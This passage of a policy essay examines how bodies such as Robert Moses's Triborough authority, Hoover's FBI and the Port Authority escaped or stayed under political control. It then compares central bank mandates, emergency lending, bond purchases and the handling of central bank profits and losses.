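Lenders would at first pay for only one deck of the Henry Hudson Bridge, at the northern tip of Manhattan, because they doubted that tolls would cover the cost of two. It opened in 1936, and once tolls came in, Moses borrowed for the second deck. The Triborough Bridge earned far more than any of his other crossings, and he used its surplus to support new loans. The Bronx–Whitestone Bridge opened in 1939 and cost $17.5 million. In 1946 the Triborough authority absorbed the authority that ran the city's tunnels, and in 1964 it opened the Verrazzano-Narrows Bridge to Staten Island. By then the Triborough authority, which had been created for one bridge, had toll crossings in all five boroughs.

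The tolls also paid for planning possible future projects, which may have mattered as much as the bridges. In 1949 Congress offered cities large subsidies to clear slums, in a programme called Title I. Hilary Ballon writes in her essay in the 2007 collection that Moses had begun planning in December 1948 and prepared the state legislation, so only New York was ready when the federal law passed in July. A mayor who turned down Moses's plan would usually have had no alternative, and might have lost the federal money.

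Moses used contracts to make other people dependent on him. Penguin Random House's summary of Caro's *The Power Broker* describes millions of dollars in legal fees, insurance commissions and building contracts that went to whoever could repay him in power. The authority kept its records closed, which made this hard to check. In a talk reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1974*, Caro says it was very important to Moses that nobody could find out how he was able to build.

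There is little sign that Moses made money from any of this. Kenneth Jackson, Ballon's co-editor, notes that Moses left an estate of only $50,000. Anti-corruption laws mostly target officials who enrich themselves, so they are poorly suited to catching one who trades contracts for support.

Moses also held as many as twelve posts at once. He was the city's parks commissioner from 1934 to 1960 and chaired the state's parks council from 1924 to 1963. After the war he coordinated the city's construction, ran its slum clearance and chaired the state's Power Authority. If he lacked enough power over a road through one post, he often had it through another. According to Gutfreund, he sometimes gained more control over a new highway by treating it as the approach to one of his bridges.

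President Roosevelt, an old enemy of Moses, tried early on to stop him from holding city and authority posts at the same time. In December 1934 the Roosevelt administration ordered that no federal public-works money go to a New York authority if any of its board members also held city office. The newspapers took Moses's side, and in March 1935 the administration backed down. Triborough had not yet opened its bridge or earned any tolls, so Moses survived on his reputation for getting things built.

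Twenty years later he was advising governors on how to vote. In an August 1955 telegram to Governor Averell Harriman, Moses (1955) recommended a resolution in favour of letting commercial banks underwrite and trade certain authority bonds. He said this would help finance Triborough and the Power Authority. Officials often advise governors, and there was nothing improper about this advice, but Moses was also one of the biggest sellers of authority bonds.

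### Did politicians want what Moses built?

Caro argues that Moses put himself above the democratic system and that his choices helped cause New York's decline. Moses replied in August 1974 with a long typed statement, defending his roads on the ground that "we live in a motorized civilization". Later critics have made this defence more carefully. According to Salon (2014), the sociologist Nathan Glazer called Caro's views "Manichean", meaning that they divide the world into good and evil. In *The Mosaic Persuasion*, Glazer welcomed Ballon and Jackson's collection as the long-awaited "counter-Caro" book.

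Jackson's main evidence comes from other cities. Los Angeles built nine hundred miles of highways in the twentieth century, far more than New York. Newark built more public housing per head, under an official whom Jackson considers as arrogant as Moses. Detroit's voters chose highways over public transport in the 1920s. On this view, Moses was "swimming with the tide of history", and elected officials let him build because they and most voters wanted the same things he did. Barkan similarly complains in *Robert Moses and Racism* that Caro neglects what other cities were doing at the time.

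This is a strong argument against blaming Moses for the age of the motorway, but it is weaker evidence that anyone controlled him. Alter's warning about bodies that nobody punishes applies here. If mayors and governors agreed with Moses about most roads, we cannot learn who was in charge from those roads, only from the cases where they disagreed.

Moses was not free to do anything he liked, and Ballon and Jackson describe several of his defeats. In 1939 he wanted a bridge from Brooklyn to the southern end of Manhattan, but he lost to opponents who wanted a tunnel. In the 1950s he failed to put a road through Washington Square Park, and he never built his planned expressways across Manhattan. Ballon and Jackson add that he often trimmed projects to satisfy objectors, and that he encouraged people to believe he was all-powerful because the belief was useful to him.

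For most of Moses's career, however, the mayors who appointed Triborough's board were not the ones who defeated him. The city approved the 1939 bridge, largely because Triborough had money and the city did not, but the federal War Department, whose permission was needed for bridges over shipping channels, stopped it. The later defeats came from residents who organised against him when his projects had moved from the edges of the region into crowded neighbourhoods. Gutfreund, who does not follow Caro on other points, writes that successive mayors and governors concluded they could not do without Moses, and that the authorities operated independently, outside the usual oversight.

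Jackson also claims that New York's recovery after 1975 would have been impossible without Moses. This is hard to reconcile with his argument from other cities. If any large city would have built highways at that time, New York would probably have built many of its highways under someone else. Whether the roads were good for New York is also a separate question from whether anyone could have refused them, since an official who has escaped control can still build excellent roads and bridges.

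Caro's account can also mislead readers into concluding that public authorities always escape political control. Randolph, in *Robert Moses, Builder, Left Behind His Power Tool*, counted about 640 authorities in New York at the time of the 2007 exhibitions on Moses. Hardly any of them has produced another Moses. Authorities can borrow and build with little interference, but most have no large surplus, and few are run by someone who holds a dozen other jobs.

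### Hoover's FBI had no tolls

Unlike Triborough, the FBI depended on Congress for its budget every year and had no bond contracts to protect its powers. Hoover still escaped political control, so independent revenue and bond contracts were not necessary for escape.

The early steps were similar. When Hoover took over in 1924, after a series of scandals, the attorney general told the bureau to investigate only breaches of federal law. In August 1936 President Roosevelt met Hoover privately and asked for reports on communist and fascist activity in the United States. Moses had needed a new law to widen his job, but this request widened Hoover's without one. The Church Committee's *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), from the Senate inquiry that Frank Church chaired, confirms that the executive, not Congress, began this work.

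He then made himself useful to the people who could have stopped him. Local police forces relied on the bureau's fingerprint records, laboratory and training, and presidents relied on it for political information. In 1964, Lyndon Johnson had an FBI team report to him from the Democratic convention on civil-rights activists and other possible sources of trouble. A president who asked for this kind of help could not easily expose the bureau afterwards, because he would have exposed himself as well.

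Hoover also drew power from the FBI's files. In its public hearings, the Church Committee called the FBI's system for storing and retrieving information one of the bureau's most significant features. It recalled that Francis Biddle, attorney general in the 1940s, had warned about future uses of the files. Hoover kept the most sensitive ones in his own office. Many politicians assumed he had a file on them, and he did not need to threaten those who already feared him. There is little direct evidence that he blackmailed anyone.

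Congress could have used the budget against Hoover. In *Lack of Oversight*, a history of the FBI's relations with Congress, Stockham (2011) argues that legislators had the investigative and spending powers to oversee the bureau strictly but often deferred to presidents and attorneys general. John Rooney, who for many years chaired the House subcommittee that handled the bureau's budget, boasted that he had never cut Hoover's request. The House Appropriations Committee also depended on the bureau for help with its own work, borrowing FBI agents to investigate other agencies.

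Hoover's deception only partly excuses his overseers. The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* found that intelligence agencies sometimes hid programmes from their own lawyers, attorneys general, presidents and Congress. The FBI's internal inspectors checked whether agents were efficient but had no duty to check whether they obeyed the law. But the same report found that senior officials who knew or suspected that something was wrong often responded with silence or approval.

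In its findings on accountability, the Church Committee criticised presidents for giving firm orders to collect information on "subversive activities" without defining any limits. It also criticised Congress, under the heading "Congressional Failure to Oversee Intelligence Activity and Exert Legislative Control" (in the AARC archive's copy). Legislators have an interest in blaming the executive, so this admission is fairly good evidence that Congress was partly responsible.

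As with Moses, elected officials wanted much of what Hoover supplied. They wanted the information without knowing or asking how he got it, and they lost the ability to refuse the secret campaigns that came with it.

### What the overseers could not get elsewhere

The political scientist Eugene Lewis compared Hoover and Moses with Admiral Hyman Rickover in a 1980 book on bureaucratic power (reviewed in Woll 1981, *Public Entrepreneurship*). Rickover ran the US Navy's nuclear reactor programme from 1949 until 1982. He held posts in both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission, so he could sometimes answer an order from one with a requirement from the other. His reactors worked, and he personally interviewed the officers who would run them. The Navy twice passed him over for promotion, which would have ended his career, but in 1953 senators held up other officers' promotions until the Navy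 relented.

The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation that Congress created in 1933, is a milder case. It began by building dams for flood control, shipping and electricity, but by the later 1950s it generated most of its power from coal. People in the valley wanted cheap electricity, so their representatives defended the authority in Congress. In 1959 Congress gave it its own source of money by letting it sell up to $750 million in bonds against its power income, but the same law limited the area in which it could sell electricity. Roosevelt had also dismissed the authority's chairman in 1938, whereas nobody managed to dismiss Hoover.

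| Body | What its overseers needed | Source of money | What ended or limited its freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triborough under Moses | Finished plans and money to build them | Tolls and bonds | A governor who no longer needed him |
| FBI under Hoover | Information, and silence about it | Yearly votes in Congress | Hoover's death, then a Senate inquiry |
| Rickover's reactor programme | Safe reactors and trained officers | Yearly votes in Congress | The Reagan administration retired him at 82 |
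| Tennessee Valley Authority | Cheap power for the region | Yearly votes, then power sales and bonds | A boundary in the 1959 law |

All four had something that their overseers needed and could not easily get from anyone else. The overseers' belief that they needed it was enough, even if they were wrong. Moses often threatened to resign, and mayors and governors gave in. When he threatened Governor Nelson Rockefeller with this in 1962, Rockefeller accepted his resignation, and the state's parks kept running.

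The source of the money and the strength of the legal protection affected how long the freedom from political control lasted. Hoover's power depended on his own files, alliances and reputation, and much of it ended when he died in 1972. Moses lost control of Triborough when the state merged it into a larger transport agency in 1968, but the promises to its bondholders are still in the law.

### A veto at the Port Authority

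The Port of New York Authority, the model for Triborough, had most of the same features. New York and New Jersey created it by compact in 1921. It too collected tolls, sold bonds and had a powerful, long-serving director, Austin Tobin. In a statement from the 1970s bond litigation that Lone Dissent reproduces, the authority described moving from separate accounts for each facility to "a pot of pooled revenues". Its contracts with bondholders limited how it could use that money.

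The main difference was that the governors could veto the authority's decisions, a power no mayor of New York had over Triborough. Each governor appoints six of the twelve commissioners, and a decision needs votes from both states. Since 1927 the authority has had to send the minutes of its meetings to both governors. Each then has ten days, not counting weekends and holidays, to veto the actions of their own state's commissioners. One governor can therefore block any decision without dismissing anybody, passing a law or breaking a promise to bondholders.

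A veto like this can work without anyone using it, because commissioners who expect one will find out beforehand what the governors want. A witness in the bond litigation, whose testimony is also in the Lone Dissent collection, said that the authority itself had drawn up a programme for more work on public transport and presented it to the two governors, who had the final say and adopted it.

Other checks on the Port Authority were weaker. Federal law required tolls on the Authority's interstate bridges to be "reasonable and just" and let a federal official set them. According to a statement of agreed facts in the same Lone Dissent files, federal officials rejected complaints about the tolls in 1937 and every year from 1947 to 1950.

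The veto was probably not the only reason the Port Authority stayed more answerable. Two states, often with different interests, watched it, and Tobin never collected a dozen other public offices as Moses did. The veto also could only block action, so a governor could not use it to make the Port Authority run trains during the decades when it preferred profitable bridges and tunnels to railways that lost money.

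## Mandates and their limits

The governors of New York and New Jersey could veto a Port Authority decision only after the commissioners had made it, whereas a mandate settles in advance which decisions officials may make. But Triborough had a mandate too, so the existence of a mandate is little evidence that it constrains officials. A mandate constrains them when outsiders can measure whether the goal is met, the law ranks the goals if there are several, the law lists the permitted instruments, and someone outside the body decides whether to expand the goals or instruments.

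### What makes a mandate bind

Tucker contrasts a law that requires a central bank to meet a stated rate of inflation with one that requires price stability and full employment over the medium to long term. He calls a vague promise like the second "hardly commitment at all". If inflation reaches 5 per cent, anyone can see that a bank with a 2 per cent target has missed it, but a bank with the looser goal can answer that the medium term isn't over.

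Legislators could go further and fix the interest rate by a formula. Tucker is wary of this because most such formulas depend on the equilibrium real interest rate (roughly, the rate after inflation at which the economy neither overheats nor slows). He doubts that legislators could explain that rate, though they could explain to voters why low inflation is good. It therefore makes more sense for legislators to set a numerical inflation target and let the central bank decide how to meet it.

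A law that sets two goals also needs to rank them. When an oil shock raises inflation and unemployment together, a central bank with two unranked goals can defend raising interest rates, cutting them or leaving them alone. In his design precepts, reprinted by Money and Banking, Tucker calls for "lexicographic" objectives, meaning that the second counts only once the bank has secured the first.

Even a measurable, ranked goal does not limit how a central bank pursues it. The bank could probably raise employment by lending cheaply to car factories, and it might still hit its inflation target. Lawmakers usually prevent this by listing the transactions they permit. Katz and Miran (2024), in *Reform the Federal Reserve's Governance to Deliver Better Monetary Outcomes*, argue against relying on such limits. (Trump later appointed Miran to the Federal Reserve's board.) They say nobody can foresee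 every crisis, so a list will contain loopholes and forbid something the bank urgently needs to do. They would rather leave the bank its tools and make it answer more fully to elected politicians for using them. Their objection is good where nobody can change the list in time, but weaker where a legislature or minister can extend it quickly.

### Four mandates compared

Congress gave the Federal Reserve its present goals in November 1977. *Section 2A. Monetary policy objectives* requires it to keep the long-run growth of money and credit in line with the economy's capacity to produce, so as to promote "maximum employment, stable prices, and moderate long-term interest rates". According to the Richmond Fed (2011), one of the twelve regional banks, Senator Hubert Humphrey had proposed explicit employment goals, government jobs for people if the economy fell short, and a larger role for the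 president in monetary policy. Congress instead used wording from an earlier resolution that neither quantified nor ranked the goals. In 1978 it set numerical goals for unemployment and inflation, but these were for economic policy as a whole.

In 2012 the Federal Reserve chose a target of 2 per cent inflation, a rate at which prices double in about 35 years, as its own reading of "stable prices". Its *Statement on Longer Run Goals* (2026) records that the bank reaffirmed the target this January. The bank sets no figure for employment because, it says, the maximum changes over time and nobody can measure it directly. The R Street Institute's *Steering Central Banking Past Scylla and Charybdis (the Technocrats and the Politicians)*, a review of Tucker's book, objects that the law specifies stable prices and that the bank should not have chosen 2 per cent without the legislature.

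Still, critics can hold the bank to a published number, and Congress has had fourteen years to replace it. The bigger weakness is that a bank can change a target it chose for itself. The Federal Reserve has made two such changes without a vote in Congress. In 2020 it announced that after a period of low inflation it would aim somewhat above 2 per cent for a while, and in 2025 it dropped the idea.

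The Bundesbank Act of 1957, unlike the American law, ranked its goals. According to Country Studies' *The Bundesbank*, the duty to safeguard the currency clearly overrode the duty to support the government's economic policy. The Act set no numerical target either. It also left open whether a safe currency meant stable prices at home or a stable exchange rate, and under the fixed exchange rates of the 1960s the bank could not always have both. Separate provisions covered the bank's instruments, namely discount, lending and open-market policy. The Bundesbank (1998) reported that parliament had arranged to repeal these provisions when the European Central Bank (ECB) took over.

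The ECB's mandate follows the German model and is more explicit. Article 127 of EUR-Lex's *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2016) makes price stability the primary objective. The ECB and the national central banks must also support the Union's general economic policies, but only "without prejudice" to that objective. The treaty forbids them to buy bonds directly from governments, though not from investors who already own them. It does not define price stability, so the ECB defined it, first as inflation below 2 per cent and since 2021 as inflation of 2 per cent.

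In Britain, the government sets the inflation target. Under the Bank of England Act 1998, the bank must maintain price stability and, subject to that, support the government's policy for growth and employment. The finance minister must state in writing, at least once a year, what price stability means. In 2003 the minister replaced a target of 2.5 per cent on one price index with a target of 2 per cent on another, without needing parliament to change the law. If inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the target, the governor must write an open letter explaining why.

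| Body | Main goal in law | Ranking of goals | Who chose the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Employment, stable prices, moderate long-term interest rates | None | The bank, in 2012 |
| Bundesbank, 1957–1998 | Safeguarding the currency | Currency first | No number in law |
| ECB | Price stability | Prices first | The bank |
| Bank of England | Price stability | Prices first | The finance minister, every year |

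Under the British arrangement, a minister could raise the inflation target before an election. But the minister would have to do it in a public document, and people who sign wage or loan contracts would see it. This risk seems smaller than that of letting the bank decide what counts as its own success.

There is little evidence that ranking price stability above other goals lowers inflation. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Reserve's Mandate* (2026) compares the United States with the euro area, where price stability comes first. Inflation averaged 2.1 per cent in the United States and 1.7 per cent in the euro area from 2000 to 2020, then 4.5 and 4.2 per cent from 2021 to 2025. The employment goal is also a weak explanation for the Federal Reserve's slow response to the recent inflation. Unemployment was below 5 per cent by September 2021, yet the bank waited until March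 2022 to tighten policy. Its leaders had forecast inflation of 1.6 to 2.5 per cent for 2022, but it came to 6.6 per cent, and they would probably have made the same mistake with a single goal.

A single goal would make a central bank easier to judge, because legislators could ask whether it hit the target and, if not, why. In May 2026 the House Financial Services Committee took up a bill, H.R. 5396, that would leave the Federal Reserve with price stability as its only goal.

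### Emergency loans and bond purchases

Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, an emergency clause, lets the Federal Reserve lend outside the banking system in "unusual and exigent circumstances". The bank had hardly used the clause since the 1930s when, in March 2008, it lent about $29 billion to help JPMorgan Chase buy Bear Stearns, a failing investment bank. In April Paul Volcker, a former chairman, said the Federal Reserve had gone "to the very edge of its lawful and implied power". Kevin Warsh, who was a governor at the time and has chaired the Federal Reserve since May 2026, recalls in *Commanding Heights* (2025) that he and his colleagues took this as a warning shot from an ally. In September the Federal Reserve lent $85 billion to the insurance company AIG.

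Congress narrowed the Federal Reserve's emergency lending power in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The Federal Reserve may now use this power only through programmes open to a broad group of borrowers, so it could not repeat the AIG loan. It may not lend to insolvent firms, it needs the Treasury secretary's approval for each programme, and it must report to Congress within a week.

The pandemic tested these rules in 2020, when the Federal Reserve, with the Treasury's approval, set up programmes to buy corporate bonds, lend to states and cities, and finance loans to medium-sized firms. Congress provided up to $454 billion to absorb losses. That November the Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, refused to extend several of the programmes. The Federal Reserve objected publicly but let them close. In December Congress took back most of the unused money and passed a law against reopening the same programmes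 without its consent.

Katz and Miran still find the control too weak, because the secretary can approve or refuse a programme but cannot decide which borrowers it favours or on what terms. They are right that these are political choices, but a secretary with that power could steer newly created money to whichever industries or states the president needed, which central bank independence is partly meant to prevent. It may be better for the central bank to run such programmes only if Congress has said who should benefit.

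The 2010 limits did not cover bond purchases. When short-term interest rates were near zero, the Federal Reserve began buying government bonds and mortgage-backed securities to lower long-term rates, a policy known as quantitative easing. The Fed's ordinary powers let it buy both in the open market, with no legal ceiling on the amount. According to The Daily Upside's *Can Kevin Warsh Tame the Fed's $6.7 Trillion Balance Sheet?*, the Fed's assets grew from about $900 billion before the crisis to $4 trillion in 2014 and nearly $9 trillion in 2022. They have since fallen to $6.7 trillion. The list of permitted instruments controlled which kinds of asset the Fed bought, but nobody had considered the effect of buying trillions of dollars' worth.

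### The German judgment of May 2020

The European Central Bank (ECB) began buying government bonds on a large scale in March 2015, when inflation was near zero, and by late 2019 it and the national central banks held about €2.1 trillion of them under this programme. It said the purchases would bring inflation back towards its target. Several groups of Germans, one including the economist Bernd Lucke, complained to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court that the purchases amounted to economic policy, which the treaty leaves mainly to the member states, and that they indirectly financed governments.

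The German judges first put the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which interprets the treaties. That court upheld the programme in December 2018. It reasoned that the purchases' aim and instruments made them monetary policy, and that side effects on banks and government borrowing did not change this, since any monetary policy has such effects. It also relied on the ECB's safeguards, including a rule against holding more than a third of a country's bonds.

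On 5 May 2020 the German court refused, by seven votes to one, to follow this ruling. It held that the ECB had exceeded its powers, because the ECB had never shown that it had weighed the programme's benefits against the effects on savers, house prices, public debt and firms that survived only on cheap credit. It did not accept the claim that the ECB was illegally financing governments. The court called the European court's reasoning incomprehensible. It argued that if the ECB's stated aim settled the matter, the ECB could expand its powers almost without limit by claiming that each new measure would help it meet its inflation target. The Bundesbank would have to stop taking part unless the ECB justified the programme within three months.

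Three days later the Court of Justice replied that only it could rule that an EU institution had broken EU law. If every national court could do so, the same programme might be lawful in one country and unlawful in the next. Under the German constitution, the Bundesbank had to obey the German judges, but since 1999 it had also had to follow the ECB's guidelines and instructions.

The conflict ended without either court giving way. In June 2020 the ECB published an account of a meeting at which its council had discussed whether the purchases were proportionate, and it let the Bundesbank pass confidential papers to the German government and parliament. In July the German parliament declared itself satisfied, and the Bundesbank continued its purchases. In the spring of 2021 the Constitutional Court rejected a request to enforce its judgment. The European Commission began proceedings against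 Germany that June and dropped them in December, after the German government had formally accepted the primacy of European law and promised to do what it could to prevent a repeat.

The German court was right that an aim alone puts almost no limit on the means, but its remedy was modest. It made the ECB explain itself, which improved accountability, but the purchases continued. A body is also likely to drop a limit it set for itself once that limit starts to constrain it. The ECB's limit of one third of a country's bonds proved weaker than the Court of Justice had supposed. When the pandemic began, the ECB started another bond-buying programme and exempted it from that limit.

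### The charge of mission creep

In 2025 the Trump administration turned unease about these purchases into a general attack on the Federal Reserve. *The Fed's 'Gain of Function' Monetary Policy* (Bessent, 2025) compares the purchases to a laboratory experiment that has escaped. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, has a motive to weaken the bank because he serves a president who wants lower interest rates, but his arguments and Warsh's still deserve an answer.

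Warsh supported the first round of purchases in the 2008 crisis and still does, but he objects that the Federal Reserve never reversed course. In 2010, when markets were calm and the economy was growing, it decided to buy more government bonds. Warsh disagreed and soon resigned. He describes a ratchet in which each intervention leaves more debt and makes the economy less able to adjust by itself, so the next shock requires a bigger intervention. Cheap borrowing also made it easier for Congress to spend. The Federal Reserve's balance sheet fits this account, since it has shrunk after each crisis but never returned to its earlier size. The public's demand for banknotes explains some of the growth, but far less than all of it.

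Bessent adds that the purchases enriched people who already owned houses and shares, while small firms with floating-rate loans suffered when rates rose. Katz and Miran cite the Federal Reserve's purchases of mortgage-backed securities, which were still going on in 2022, after house prices had risen by 20 per cent in a year. Buying mortgages helps home buyers and builders more than other borrowers, and Tucker's conditions leave big choices of that kind to elected politicians.

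Warsh also accuses the Federal Reserve of taking up causes that Congress never gave it. In late 2020 it joined an international network of central banks concerned with climate change, which it left in January 2025. In 2020 it also redefined maximum employment as a "broad-based and inclusive goal". Warsh raises an objection that is hard to answer. If the new definition changed nothing, it was a political gesture, and if it changed something, Congress should have had a say.

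The main reply to these critics is that Congress assigned or accepted most of the new tasks. Bessent himself writes that Dodd-Frank "dramatically enlarged the Fed's supervisory footprint", and Warsh agrees that Congress gave the bank its supervisory role. Congress also rewrote the emergency lending power in 2010 and provided money to support it in 2020. The bond purchases served goals in the 1977 law, including employment and moderate long-term interest rates. In *Squaring the accounts of Kevin Warsh*, Hilsenrath (2025) points out that inflation averaged only 1.5 per cent in the 2010s, below the target, and that Warsh omits this from his lecture. If the Federal Reserve had stopped buying bonds in those years, it would have been further from its goal. In a column for Newsday, Jonathan Levin accuses Bessent of making the Federal Reserve a scapegoat for problems that include politicians' spending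 decisions.

This reply is convincing for bank supervision and for emergency lending since 2010, because Congress voted on both. It is less so for the bond purchases, on which Congress mostly stayed silent. That silence may mean consent, but legislators also benefited from cheap borrowing, much as New York's mayors benefited from Moses's finished plans. Bessent concedes this too when he writes that presidents and Congress came to expect the Federal Reserve to step in after their own policies failed. He presents this as a criticism of the central bank, but it applies at least as much to its overseers.

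Tucker's rule for such cases is that an agency should try to consult lawmakers' key representatives before taking a measure that is formally legal but that lawmakers never remotely contemplated. Money and Banking calls for clear published principles for the use and limits of large bond purchases. Neither proposal would have stopped the Federal Reserve in 2008, but in 2010 there was time to ask Congress what it wanted. Warsh now has the chance to write such principles. *We have a task force for that* (Campbell, 2026) reports that he announced working groups on his five main policy priorities at his first press conference as chair. Shrinking the balance sheet may be harder. The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. debt load could undercut Warsh's plan to shrink Fed balance sheet* reports that when the Senate confirmed him in May, the balance sheet was growing slowly again to keep banks supplied with reserves.

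### Several missions in one body

Even a perfect inflation target would not measure the Federal Reserve's work on financial stability. Buiter (2025), in *Is Bessent Right About the Fed?*, considers this work the Fed's most important function, yet the goals Congress set in 1977 do not mention it. Dodd-Frank expanded the Fed's responsibility for stability without stating how much stability the public wants. Lawmakers could state how often they are willing to risk a serious crisis, as Tucker suggests, or use an estimate of how far output might fall in a bad year, as Money and Banking has proposed. Both would help, but the Fed's performance would still be hard to judge because crises are rare, so ten years without one prove little, and much of the evidence is confidential information about particular banks.

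Tucker's most important rule here is that separate missions should have separate committees. He also wants lawmakers to combine missions in one institution only if this brings materially better results. There is a reasonable case for combining monetary policy and supervision on these grounds, since a central bank that lends in a panic needs to know which banks are solvent. Bessent sees a conflict of interest in this combination and points to Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023 while supervised by the same institution that was raising interest rates. Under Tucker's rule, few people would sit on both committees, but each committee would stay fully informed about the other's debates.

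The Federal Reserve does not meet this standard. Its seven governors are responsible for supervision and also hold seven of the twelve votes on interest rates. Katz and Miran want to move supervision and crisis lending to new sections of the Federal Reserve under presidential appointees. Warsh would keep independence for monetary policy but thinks the bank deserves no particular deference as a supervisor. Both proposals go further than Tucker's, but all three require a separate justification for independence in each task.

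The stability mission is the part of the Federal Reserve's work that most resembles Hoover's. Presidents told him to collect information on "subversive activities", a job with no end point. Triborough had one at first, the repayment of its bonds, but the power to refinance them removed it. Central banks have no end point either, but government statisticians outside the bank publish the inflation rate every month, so anyone could see in 2022 that the Federal Reserve had missed its target. There was no comparable figure for how many bridges New York needed or how many subversives the FBI had left to find.

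## Who controls the income and the surplus

A vague goal is less dangerous in a body that has to ask for money before it can pursue that goal. Triborough lived on tolls and the Federal Reserve lives on interest, so neither has depended on money voted each year by a legislature. Since both were self-financing in this sense, self-financing alone cannot explain why only Triborough escaped control. A better explanation is what each did with its surplus, the money left after paying its bills. Triborough kept its surplus and built with it, whereas the Federal Reserve hands nearly all of its surplus to the Treasury.

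### From interest to remittance

The Federal Reserve buys bonds with money it creates, both as banknotes and as deposits that commercial banks hold with it. It earns interest on the bonds but pays none on the banknotes, of which the public holds about $2.4 trillion, so in ordinary times it earns far more than it spends. The Congressional Research Service (2026) describes the income on these assets as the Federal Reserve's main source of finance.

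The law fixes the order in which the twelve regional Reserve Banks use this income. They first pay their costs, including a levy that the Board of Governors charges them for its expenses. Then they pay a dividend of at most 6 per cent to the commercial banks that own their shares. They may hold a small reserve, called the surplus, and the rest goes to the Treasury as a remittance. They remitted $1.36 trillion between 2001 and September 2022, according to Wolf Street's *Fed’s Operating Losses Declined to $19 Billion in 2025*.

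By design, Congress does not vote on the Federal Reserve's budget. In 1933 it wrote into law that the Board's levy does not count as government money. The official summary of the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the ruling that kept Lisa Cook in office, lists "a budget free of congressional control" among the features that separate the Fed from ordinary politics.

Congress taxed the Reserve Banks' profits at first but abolished the tax in 1933. In 1947 the Federal Reserve began paying about 90 per cent of its profits to the Treasury on its own initiative. Congress made the payments compulsory only in 2015, when it capped the surplus at $10 billion and took the excess, about $19 billion, to help pay for roads. It has since lowered the cap to help pay for other unrelated laws, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Fed's Balance Sheet and Quantitative Tightening* explains. The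 cap is now $6.785 billion for all twelve Reserve Banks together. For nearly seventy years, the main limit on the Federal Reserve's wealth was its own custom of paying the Treasury, although its officials presumably knew that Congress would pass a law if they stopped.

Costs are the weak point because the Board approves them itself and they reduce the remittance to the Treasury. In 2025 the Trump administration attacked the renovation of the Board's headquarters, whose estimated cost had risen from $1.9 billion to about $2.5 billion. Trump was looking for ways to put pressure on the chairman, Jerome Powell, but no committee of Congress had to approve the work, and it did reduce the amount the Treasury received.

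### Losses without a vote

After 2020 the Federal Reserve bought trillions of dollars of bonds at low fixed interest rates. It paid for them with deposits on which it pays a variable rate. When it raised interest rates to fight inflation, it immediately had to pay banks more, while its income from the bonds hardly changed. The result appears in the Federal Reserve's audited accounts for 2024 and 2025 and in the half-year accounts it published in August (Federal Reserve, 2026).

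| Billions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest earned | 158.8 | 155.3 | 84.8 |
| Interest paid | −226.8 | −167.4 | −65.4 |
| Other income | 0.3 | 3.1 | 0.2 |
| Operating costs and levies | −9.9 | −9.8 | −5.5 |
| Profit or loss | −77.6 | −18.7 | 14.1 |

The Federal Reserve records its accumulated losses as a "deferred asset", which is the amount it must earn before remittances resume. If a Reserve Bank loses 10 one year and has 4 left over the next, it keeps the 4 and still has 6 to make up. In June 2026 the deferred asset was $235.5 billion, about five times the Reserve Banks' capital, and a private bank with such losses would have closed long ago.

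By 26 August, the Federal Reserve still had $233.5 billion in losses to recover, according to FRED's *Liabilities and Capital* (2026), a weekly series from the St. Louis Fed. The figure had barely changed all month. At the pace of the first half of 2026, the Federal Reserve would need almost fifteen years to recover these losses. But each Reserve Bank keeps its own account, and those with no losses left to recover paid the Treasury $5.2 billion in those six months.

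In a May report on its balance sheet, the Federal Reserve (2026) maintained that its losses do not affect its ability to conduct monetary policy. This is right in a narrow sense, because it can always pay its bills by creating deposits. It can therefore raise interest rates without asking Congress for money. On the June figures, an increase of a quarter of a percentage point costs the Federal Reserve about $8 billion a year, and it raised rates in September anyway. If it had to ask Congress to cover that cost, some members would probably ask for lower rates in return.

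But taxpayers bear the loss. Macroeconomic Policy Nexus' *The Fed’s Losses, Atlanta’s Lesson, and the Case for Balance-Sheet Reform* points out that the federal deficit is larger without the remittances. Katz and Miran object that large bond purchases also change how long the government's debt runs, which they think the Treasury should decide. When the Federal Reserve buys a 30-year bond with a bank deposit, the government as a whole swaps a rate fixed for 30 years for one that can change at the Fed's next meeting. This saved taxpayers money while rates were low, so the $1.36 trillion of remittances includes gains from the same swap, and Congress did not vote on those gains or on the losses.

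Britain handled the financial risk of central bank bond purchases better. Before the Bank of England began buying government bonds in 2009, the finance minister agreed that the Treasury would take any profits and cover any losses. The bank still chose its policy, but an elected politician had publicly accepted that risk.

American politicians were slow to notice the cost of the interest the Federal Reserve pays to banks. In 2025 Senators Ted Cruz and Rand Paul proposed to ban these payments, which would appear to save money. But the payments are also the Fed's main means of keeping short-term interest rates up, so a ban would change monetary policy as well as the federal budget. Even though nobody votes on a central bank's budget, it can lose some of its protection if its finances become a political embarrassment.

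### The Bundesbank's profit

German law required the Bundesbank to transfer profit to the federal government from the start. Under the Bundesbank Act of 1957, a fifth of the yearly profit went into a legal reserve until the reserve reached 5 per cent of the banknotes in circulation. The bank could add limited amounts to other reserves, and the government received the rest. Parliament did not vote on the bank's budget.

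A duty to hand over profits can still let a government interfere, because somebody has to decide what counts as profit. In 1997 Germany was struggling to bring its deficit below 3 per cent of GDP, the limit for joining the euro. The finance minister, Theo Waigel, wanted the Bundesbank to revalue its gold, which it carried on its books at far below the market price, and to pay over part of the gain that year. The bank publicly accused him of interfering with its independence. Waigel had to give way on the timing, so the money could not help the 1997 budget. A law that fixes the share of profit to be paid should therefore fix the accounting rules too.

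Germany had already reduced the temptation in another way. From the mid-1990s the government could use only the first DM 7 billion of each year's Bundesbank profit for ordinary spending. The rest went towards old debts, many of them inherited from East Germany, so a finance minister had less to gain from a larger profit.

Like the Federal Reserve, the Bundesbank has run into losses since interest rates rose. In 2024 it lost €19.2 billion, its first loss since 1979, which it is carrying forward to offset against future profits. The last year for which it paid the government anything was 2019.

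### What a toll surplus can build

Triborough used its tolls first to run and repair its crossings, then to pay interest and principal on its bonds and maintain the reserves that its bond contracts required. It controlled the surplus and could spend it directly on a new project, but it could build far more by borrowing against it.

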